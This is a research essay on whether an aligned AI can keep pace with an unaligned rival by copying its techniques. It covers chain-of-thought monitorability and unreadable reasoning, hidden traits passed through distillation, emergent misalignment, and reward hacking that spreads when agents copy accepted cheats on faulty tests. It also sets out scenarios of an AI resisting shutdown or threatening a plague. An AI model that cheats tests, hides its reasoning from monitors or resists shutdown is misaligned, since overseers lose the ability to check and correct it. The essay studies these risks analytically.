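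The same lag in months also means a larger capability gap when the frontier moves faster. Before reasoning models, the frontier on Epoch's index rose by about 6 points a year, so a four-month lag equaled 2 points. At the later rate of 14 points a year, it equals nearly 5. The pace may have risen again. The best score was about 159 in late April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by early November. At that rate, about 27 points a year, a four-month lag equals 9 points. This last estimate is rough because Epoch revises old scores as it adds new results. Index points also do not translate directly into productivity, so none of these lags gives a value for the catch-up rate, c.

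An unaligned leader that didn't need customers could also close most of the channels that today's followers rely on. Followers could still make inferences from its actions, but they would learn much less that way than from 100 billion tokens of its output.

Today's fast followers also spend little time on safety. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, and none of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. These researchers work for a competitor, but CAISI and UK AISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Followers may catch up so fast partly because the leaders pause to test their models and the followers mostly don't. If the leader were an unaligned AI, the follower would have to pause for testing instead.

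## Which techniques an aligned AI could copy within its constraints

The developers that have stayed within a year of the frontier could use almost anything they managed to copy, but a developer of aligned AI would have to forgo some techniques. Suppose an unaligned AI finds a way to cut its costs by a fifth. If the saving comes from a better chip, the aligned AI can use the same chip, but if it comes from cheating suppliers, the aligned AI may understand how the cheating works and still not do it, because the people it serves would object.

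How far copying can narrow the gap therefore depends on what puts the unaligned AI ahead. Its possible advantages fall into four groups.

| Source of the advantage | Example | Does copying close the gap? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | A more efficient chip design | Yes, after a delay |
| Techniques that break a constraint | Deceiving partners, ignoring harm to others | No |
| Simple goals | Never having to ask people what they want | No, because there is no technique to copy |
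| Techniques that are costly to check | Reasoning that humans can't read | Partly, because the cost of checking remains |

One invention can belong to several groups. A new training method might use mathematics that is available to anyone but produce models whose reasoning nobody can follow.

### General knowledge

A chip does the same calculations whatever its owner wants, so the catch-up models apply unchanged to chip designs, and a gap in chip designs stops compounding if copying is fast enough. AI systems that run on similar hardware also avoid most of the mismatch that makes a maize variety useless against another continent's pests. Christiano mainly has such advantages in mind when he defends the strategy-stealing assumption. He writes that an aligned AI can copy an unaligned AI's way of making money exactly, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead".

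### Techniques that break a constraint

An unaligned AI might borrow money on false promises, or run factories without filters and let other people breathe the smoke. An aligned AI chooses not to copy these methods, so better information about them doesn't help it catch up.

When an aligned AI can't copy a technique within its constraints, it can still look for a substitute, as Gerschenkron's latecomers did when they lacked something the pioneers had. For example, an AI that won't lie to a bank to get a loan can offer collateral instead. The substitute will usually take more resources, because otherwise the unaligned AI would have used it too.

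Humans can also remove the advantage of using a forbidden technique. Christiano lists scruples among eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. He writes that strong preferences about how to acquire resources probably break it, "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". In his view, a large coalition doesn't have to match everything a minority does, because it can stop the minority from doing it. For example, a fine that costs more than a filter removes the advantage of polluting. But the majority would have to notice the violation, trace it and agree on a response, and an unaligned AI would try to prevent all three.

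Threats are harder to deal with. Christiano imagines a world where 99% of agents share one set of values and 1% hold another. The minority threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority can't make the same threat, because it has far more to lose. An AI that wants only paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, which would kill people but not machines. Humans might be able to make a comparable threat against the complicated infrastructure that machines depend on. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this kind of bargaining is. He worries less about parties that gain by recklessly risking everyone's survival, because he thinks someone trying to kill everyone is more likely to succeed than someone reckless is to do it by accident.

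### Simple goals

An AI that maximizes paperclips can put any resource it gets straight into making them, while an AI that serves people has to find out what they want, keep them alive and well enough to decide, and protect them from manipulation. If the AI that serves people defines its goal as whatever a particular person wants, anyone who changes that person's mind also changes the goal.

Several other items on Christiano's list are of this kind. AIs whose goals are easy to write down might agree on an explicit compromise and form one efficient coalition, while humans might not be able to form 99 equally efficient ones. He thinks humans have decent ways around this, such as holding lotteries to concentrate influence, dividing what a coalition produces, or letting members vote to block certain uses of it. It may also be easier to persuade people of a simple ideology than of subtler values,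 so a party with simple values gains more from persuasion.

People also want things other than influence over the distant future. If an unaligned AI with 1% of all resources spends everything on that influence, while humans spend a tenth of what they have on it, the AI accounts for about 9% of the spending on influence. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage and suggests that the majority could recover some of it by taxing savers.

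The advantage is one-time only if each party divides its resources just once. In an AK economy, differences in saving compound. With the earlier numbers, if one party invests 25% of its output and another invests 30%, the first party's wealth relative to the second's halves every 15 years. Copying techniques can't offset this, though a tax could.

Human judgement also takes time. If people review each of the aligned AI's improvements for a month before it can use them, it follows its rival's path one month behind. The formula for a fixed delay, e^(gD), puts the rival 1.5% ahead when growth is 18% a year and 28% ahead when growth is 300% a year. People can shorten the delay by leaving more decisions to the AI, but then they have to trust it more.

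### A two-part model

A small model shows how much the forbidden techniques matter. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Split productivity into a part that rests on techniques both sides may use and a part that rests on techniques only the unaligned AI may use. For the second part, the aligned AI has to make do with permitted substitutes. Let θ be the share of productivity in this forbidden part, so that a 1% advantage there raises total productivity by about θ%. The aligned AI's productivity relative to the unaligned AI's is then

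P^(1−θ) × F^θ

where P is its relative level in the permitted part and F is its relative level in the forbidden part. Copying can raise P, but it can't raise F. If the unaligned AI's advantage in the forbidden part grows by d a year, the aligned AI's relative productivity falls by

θd

a year forever, however fast it copies the rest. The table sets d to 3 percentage points. The fourth column assumes that the aligned AI fully matches its rival in the permitted part, and the last column assumes that copying keeps it at five-sixths of its rival's level there, as in the earlier example of the exponential form.

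| Forbidden share, θ | Relative loss per year | Time to halve | After 100 years, P = 1 | After 100 years, P = 5/6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 231 years | 74% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 0.75% | 92 years | 47% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 46 years | 22% | 20% |

When θ is 0.5, perfect copying of everything permitted raises the aligned AI's position after a century by only two percentage points.

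The forbidden techniques might instead give a one-time gain. If they make the unaligned AI 50% better in the forbidden part and then stop improving, the aligned AI stays at 96% of the unaligned AI's productivity when θ is 0.1 and at 82% when θ is 0.5. In an ordinary economy, copying would keep the whole gap constant. In an AK economy with the earlier numbers, even a 4% shortfall would lower the aligned AI's growth by about 0.9 percentage points a year, and its relative wealth would halve in about 75 years.

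Many gains from breaking constraints look like one-time gains. A factory that removes its filters saves their cost, but it can't remove them again next year. A swindler can take at most what the victims have, and they grow more careful. A lasting d requires forbidden techniques that keep improving. This seems more likely if the constraint rules out a way of doing research, since each discovery can then lead to others that the aligned AI doesn't reach.

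The share θ may also change. If forbidden techniques improve fastest and the unaligned AI can use them for more and more tasks, θ rises and the loss speeds up. If production is instead like the chain in Jones's comparison, the weakest link limits total output. The forbidden techniques then bring little advantage if a shortage of power stations holds back both sides equally. But if the aligned AI's substitutes are its own weakest link, they can slow everything it does.

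### What readable reasoning costs

An aligned AI may be free to use a technique once someone has checked that it is safe, so the gap would depend on how much work the check takes. The most important case is probably building smarter AI. Christiano thinks this is the most likely way for the strategy-stealing assumption to fail. If people can build smart AI but can't give it their own goals, building a smarter AI helps only those who share its goals.

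One of the main ways to check a reasoning model at present is to read its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes this as a new and fragile opportunity for safety and asks which designs would reduce it. It is fragile because writing everything down may be inefficient. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* ("neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that humans can't read), a model loses a lot of information when it turns its thoughts into text, although reasoning in ordinary language may work so well that training rarely leads away from it.

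OpenAI may already have moved slightly in that direction. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) discusses a report that the company's Astra model uses recurrent depth, which lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything. This makes a smaller, cheaper model perform better but leaves less written reasoning to read. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

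DeepSeek measured how a simple readability constraint affected performance. Its models tended to mix languages in their reasoning as they learned by trial and error, so its researchers added a reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment in which they trained a model with 7 billion parameters with and without this reward. The model mixed languages more and more during training without the reward, but when trained with it, kept to one language and did about as well in maths and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the output easier to read.

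This suggests a small alignment tax, but the constraint was weak, because a model can reason in a single language and still leave out the considerations that decided its answer. The model was also small, and a larger one might benefit more from unreadable reasoning.

How much a constraint reduces performance also depends on how developers impose it. *CLARity* (2025) reports an attempt to make a model's reasoning consistent by rewarding text that matched fixed patterns. Answer accuracy fell by 11.4% because the model learned to write short responses that fitted the patterns. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and variable relationship between how capable models were and how much their reasoning revealed. In one small model, training on instruction-following made the reasoning highly monitorable but substantially reduced performance.

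Other safety training doesn't always make a model noticeably less capable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a method that adds synthetic texts to a model's ordinary training data, and found only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

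Like the definitions of the alignment tax, these measurements don't show whether the tax is a level gap or a growth gap. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, measures how much one model's reasoning performance drops after safety training. A test of only the first generation of models can't distinguish a constant 5% loss from one that compounds by 5% each generation, which would leave the aligned AI with 60% of its rival's productivity after ten generations.

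Some evidence suggests that keeping an AI's reasoning readable could become a greater handicap. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. Models did more unwritten reasoning when their base model (the version before any specialised training) was better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could also make a model better at controlling how its chain of thought looks. OpenAI's researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent, though they call both of their measures imperfect. The LessWrong writer draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further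 evidence that better text prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning.

If this continues, a developer that insists on reading all important reasoning will give up more with each generation, because it will have to forgo improvements that everyone else uses. It could instead use the better models and find other ways to check them. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its output. This stage made the reasoning easier to monitor in three models that had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor.

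It may also be possible to check reasoning that never becomes text. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found that current models that reason in internal states instead of words largely follow processes researchers can interpret. These models are much less capable than the AI systems that matter here, so the result is only mildly reassuring. If methods of checking improve as fast as unreadable reasoning does, the aligned AI's disadvantage from avoiding it stays a level gap. If they improve more slowly, unreadable reasoning gradually joins the forbidden part of the two-part model.

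### Matching a strategy without copying it

An aligned AI can't copy a strategy that it can't observe or understand. Wei Dai raised this problem in the comments on Christiano's post and suggested "strategy matching" as a less misleading name than "strategy stealing". Christiano answered that he imagined the aligned AI using whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its strategy, rather than watching its rival. If both are equally good at working out how to gain influence, each can find a good strategy by itself.

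In the growth models, Christiano's argument concerns the own-growth rate, g, rather than the catch-up rate, c. If g is the same for both AIs, copying only has to close any initial lead the unaligned AI has. Copying matters more if alignment slows the aligned AI's own research. If the aligned AI is worse at finding strategies, Christiano's argument doesn't show that it can keep up, and copying can let it keep up only where it can observe the unaligned AI's results and is allowed to use them.

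Christiano also argues that size gives the majority options that a minority lacks. For example, if a group prefers to work with people who share its values, the majority can do the same and will find more partners. Some advantages are harder to match, as when a parliament's obscure procedures happen to favour one set of values. The majority may then have no equivalent move within that parliament, but it can set up a different parliament if it has kept that option open. He concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough that people can act as if it were, and then look at the ways it might fail.

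Of the 23 readers who put a probability on this conclusion, only four chose a figure above 50%, and the median was 28%. This is a small, self-selected group, so the responses show little more than that the claim is disputed. Rohin Shah, another commenter on Christiano's post, thought humans probably would keep their 99% if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting among themselves. He was more worried that they would build unaligned AI without having solved alignment, in which case the argument's starting assumption would not hold.

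### Wei Dai's objection

Dai's main objection was that a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't manipulate them, can't compete with an AI that defers to nobody. Dai argued that an AI which respects its users' present wishes will also respect their mistakes. One common mistake is failing to understand a complicated strategy, so the corrigible AI can't use strategies its users don't understand, while its unaligned rival can.

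Dai first asked what would happen if the user didn't realise that a resource was worth having, such as a strategic location, a good reputation or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano replied that the user doesn't need to know which resources matter. If the user expects that other agents are gathering more useful resources, the AI will serve the user better by copying them.

Dai replied with an analogy to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A human player can know that the AI is getting better positions without knowing how to reach such positions. The player's only remedy is to let another AI that plays directly to win choose every move, and to give up any say in how it wins.

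Dai then restated the problem as a "fundamental tension" between corrigibility and long-term success. Christiano replied that he had broad wishes in mind. The user tells the AI to make money and ensure that the user keeps control of it, or simply to acquire influence that the user can direct later, rather than to start a car company. An AI with such broad instructions can choose strategies that the user would never have thought of.

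Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writings had described AIs with much narrower tasks, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano seemed to him to rely on narrow preferences when arguing that the AI would be safe and on broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano replied that the narrow designs were steps in training. He said the AI that people finally use would learn from an even smarter AI, which would take account of everything an unaligned AI knows when judging which resources are worth having. He used "preferences" to mean what the user would want on reflection, which may differ from what the user says now.

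This is a reasonable answer to the chess example, but it makes the AI's safety depend on how well it predicts what people would want on reflection. Dai pointed out that an AI might decide, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, and then resist being switched off. Christiano accepted that people might on reflection prefer an AI that isn't corrigible, and suggested that enforcing corrigibility anyway might be safer. Enforcing it would bring back some of the disadvantage Dai worried about.

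Near the end of the discussion, Dai argued that even if corrigibility is easy to learn, the AI would also have to learn how people want to reflect and whose reflection counts. Dai had seen no argument that this was easy. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said the main way to fail seemed to be that it wasn't. They didn't settle whether people could tell that an AI had understood them correctly.

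Despite their long argument, the two by then agreed that an aligned AI can keep up only if people let it use strategies they don't fully understand. People could still evaluate those strategies with the help of other AI systems, as Christiano proposed elsewhere. If that evaluation is quick and reliable, people lose little by deferring to the AI. If people have to understand each plan themselves, the aligned AI can't adopt new strategies faster than people can learn them, however fast it could copy them. Copying would then have a maximum speed, as in the logistic form, and a rival that kept accelerating would pull away.

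### Copying in both directions

An unaligned AI has good reason to hide its methods, and without customers or employees it could hide them better than today's developers can. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares the situation to a hedge fund that expects to keep at least 90% of all wealth by copying its competitor. The plan may fail because the competitor keeps its trades secret or because the fund can't make the same trades.

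However, an AI that controls 1% of the world's resources gives up most of the gains from trade if it stays hidden. It also can't build large factories or buy many chips without someone noticing.

Dai suggested that the best way to gain resources might involve computer processes that suffer, which humans would refuse to create. An unaligned AI could even choose such methods because humans wouldn't copy them. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure whether this was possible. If it is, the unaligned AI in the two-part model can raise θ on purpose. It would do so only if the forbidden method was nearly as productive as the best permitted one, since otherwise it would be slowing its own growth.

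If humans and their AI systems hold 99% of all resources and make discoveries in proportion, they make 99 out of every 100. The unaligned AI, rather than the aligned AI, would then lag in general knowledge and depend on copying. Its own research would also give it fewer discoveries to choose from, which might keep d small.

The unaligned AI can use everything humans invent, but humans can use only part of what it invents. If every permitted technique spreads instantly in both directions, P stays at one and only the loss from forbidden techniques remains. The humans' greater output of ideas then speeds up both sides equally.

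Humans would do better if their discoveries spread more slowly. To offset the loss from forbidden techniques, their lead in the permitted part has to grow by θd/(1 − θ) a year. With d at 3 points, this is a third of a point when θ is 0.1 and 3 points when θ is 0.5. But as in the earlier models, the unaligned AI's copying eventually stops that lead from growing. If humans innovate one point a year faster and the unaligned AI copies them with a catch-up rate of 5%, their lead in the permitted part settles at 20%. That makes up for about 55 years of losses when θ is 0.1 and about six years when θ is 0.5.

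Humans could extend this period by keeping their best methods secret. But the symmetry argument requires each of 99 separate blocs to do as well as the unaligned AI, and the blocs can't all use a method unless they share it. A secret known to 99 blocs is much easier to steal than one known to a single AI.

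## What can come along with a copied technique

Even a permitted technique can change the AI that copies it, depending on how it is copied. A developer can learn how a rival's method works, then write its own code and train its model on its own data. Or it can distil the rival's model without knowing why that model's outputs are good. Distillation is often quicker, but the new model learns whatever helps it reproduce those outputs, including patterns that nobody has noticed.

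### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can acquire another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and describe the experiments in full in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher", OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, kept 10,000 of the rest, and fine-tuned (trained further) a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% after. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

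Misalignment spread in the same way. The researchers made a teacher misaligned by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. Its students gave misaligned answers to harmless questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. A more realistic test used the teacher's written reasoning on school maths problems. The researchers threw away 56% of it, including every solution with a wrong answer and everything another model judged suspect. The students still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and some of these recommended murder or endorsed eliminating humanity.

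Cloud and colleagues found that training a model on numbers generated by the owl-loving teacher passed on the teacher's preference for owls, but putting the same numbers in a model's prompt didn't make it name owls more often.

They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. Let Δ_T be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and Δ_S the change that training on the teacher's outputs makes in the student. If the two start with the same parameters and each takes one sufficiently small step, then

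Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

whatever the training data are about. The product is positive if the two changes point in broadly the same direction and zero if they are perpendicular. Imitation therefore moves the student towards the teacher or sideways, but never away from it. Real training takes many steps and the filters alter the data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the effect in practice.

### When the effect weakens

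The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same base model. In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, traits generally failed to pass between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that transfer between different models generally fails because the internal direction that represents a trait in one model helps predict that model's own text but is less useful for predicting another model's.

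A shared base model makes it much easier for a trait to pass from teacher to student, but it isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small student models on numbers generated by teacher models, then looked at the students that favoured the teacher's preferred animal more than any control student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, the median rise in that animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. It was 0.8 points when the models had the same design but different starting parameters and a different order of training data, and 2.5 points when the designs differed. However, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when the teacher also supplied its probabilities for each next word, which a rival that wants to keep its lead has little reason to publish.

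Other researchers have found the effect to be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it depends on a common shortcut in which developers train a small set of added parameters and leave the originals fixed. The effect disappeared in their experiments when they trained all the parameters, although Tang and colleagues did find it in that case. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf 50% of the time under the standing instructions used in its training, but only 13% without them.

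van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the original result but found that it varied widely. Alibaba's Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician 78% of the time after training on a Trump-favouring teacher's numbers, compared with 0.06% for a control. Some animals became less popular with students of the teachers that favoured them, and the French model Ministral showed almost no effect.

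This fragility is only partly reassuring, because tests can easily miss a trait that appears under one prompt and not another. The risk is greatest if the unaligned AI is a version of the aligned AI whose training went wrong, since the two then share a base model. Text from an unaligned AI that strangers built on an unrelated base model would probably pass on little.

### Copied data that teach more than the task

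The outputs of an unaligned AI may also contain visibly bad behaviour, and training on it can do more harm than the behaviour itself suggests. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions all contained security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with none before. For GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%. The same code had no such effect when the user in each example explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code.

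Every example in that training set was bad, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few forbidden shortcuts would do in a large body of good work. But removing the shortcuts may not be enough. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) took a Llama model that gave misaligned answers 7% of the time and made from it a teacher that did so 83% of the time. Among students trained only on the teacher's harmless replies, the rate reached 58% with replies to a broad range of everyday requests and 26% with solutions to maths problems.

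This suggests that an aligned AI would take on less misalignment from an unaligned AI's mathematics than from its advice, although 26% is still far above where the students started. The students also became misaligned, at a rate of 67%, when they wrote the replies to the everyday requests themselves and the teacher only scored each word. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that hidden traits can pass through the scores that one model gives another's work. Askin and colleagues conclude that the safety of distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the content of the data.

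### Imitating an accepted cheat

AI agents can pick up forbidden methods without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and required them to report any task they couldn't complete.

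When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

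The agents copied a method that worked but that their instructions ruled out. Vaid offers two explanations, and the experiments support both. One is that the label acts as permission. Of 68 lone agents with no cheat to copy, 30 cheated after being told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. The other is that the record supplies a method, since a teammate's cheat was working code for a test that honest code could not pass. When an AI reviewer assigned the labels, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

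In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a rule that an aligned AI must reimplement everything itself would not have stopped them. The owl numbers had no effect on a model that only read them, because they contained nothing it could recognise and use. A model can, however, understand a cheat and rebuild it.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case in a group of 100 Google DeepMind agents that were proving mathematical theorems. One agent found that it could make an unproven statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

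Cheating did not always spread in Vaid's experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Early warnings from honest agents also helped. When the record had no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. A fresh agent that had only its predecessor's notes cheated little more than usual, so the habit hardly outlasted the conversation. Vaid leaves open whether the effect would last if developers trained later models on the accepted work.

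If an unaligned rival visibly succeeds with a forbidden method and goes unpunished, the aligned AI's agents see that the method works and take the lack of punishment as something close to permission. This can happen even though the rival is not a teammate and nobody would label its methods as accepted.

### Checking lowers the catch-up rate

An aligned AI can protect itself by checking each technique before it adopts it. Suppose it has a fixed budget for adopting techniques and that checking one costs k times as much as copying it. It can then adopt only 1/(1 + k) as many, so its catch-up rate falls from c to

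c/(1 + k)

The table uses the earlier example, in which the leader's own-growth rate is 3%, the laggard's is 2% and the catch-up rate without checks is 5%.

| Cost of checking relative to copying, k | Catch-up rate | Long-run ratio, exponential form | Long-run ratio, logistic form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 83% | 80% |
| 0.15 | 4.3% | 81% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 77% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 67% | 50% |
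| 4 | 1% | 50% | Falls toward zero |

If k is 1.5, the laggard settles at two-thirds of the leader's productivity instead of five-sixths. In the earlier example of a fully automated economy, the laggard would grow at 10.3% a year instead of 14.2%, and its relative wealth would halve every 9 years instead of every 18.

AI can speed up checking, but it will probably speed up innovation and copying as well, so the laggard's position depends on how much each speeds up. If only checking became ten times as fast, k would fall from 1.5 to 0.15 and the laggard would recover almost all of the lost ground. If all three became ten times as fast, the laggard would stay at 67% in the exponential form. If only innovation and copying sped up tenfold, the growth gap would widen to ten points while the catch-up rate rose only to 3.1%, because checking would use up nearly the whole budget. The laggard would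 then settle at 24%.

Some early results suggest that checking for hidden traits can become easy. Inspecting the data is not promising, since Cloud and colleagues asked a model to identify the hidden traits in it and the model did no better than chance. Inspecting the student works better. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that identified the hidden trait of nearly every student from its parameters alone. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that finds and blocks such traits without making the student worse at its task. These tests mostly involve simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, and a goal that a model has reason to conceal may be harder to find.

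A developer can also avoid using the rival's outputs. One team studies the method and describes it in writing, and another builds it from the description with its own data. Hidden patterns in the rival's text then can't reach the new model, and a forbidden step is easier to spot in a description than in a million lines of output. This works only for methods that somebody understands, and it means giving up distillation. In the earlier example of a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power, giving up distillation would lengthen the lag from a little over four months to about nine.

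An unaligned AI has the same problem when it copies from an aligned one. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students on the outputs of an aligned teacher, and the students' alignment returned almost to its original level. Developers could use this kind of training to repair a model that has picked up bad traits. An unaligned AI that wants to keep its goals would also have a reason to check what it learns from humans' AI, and checking would slow its catch-up.
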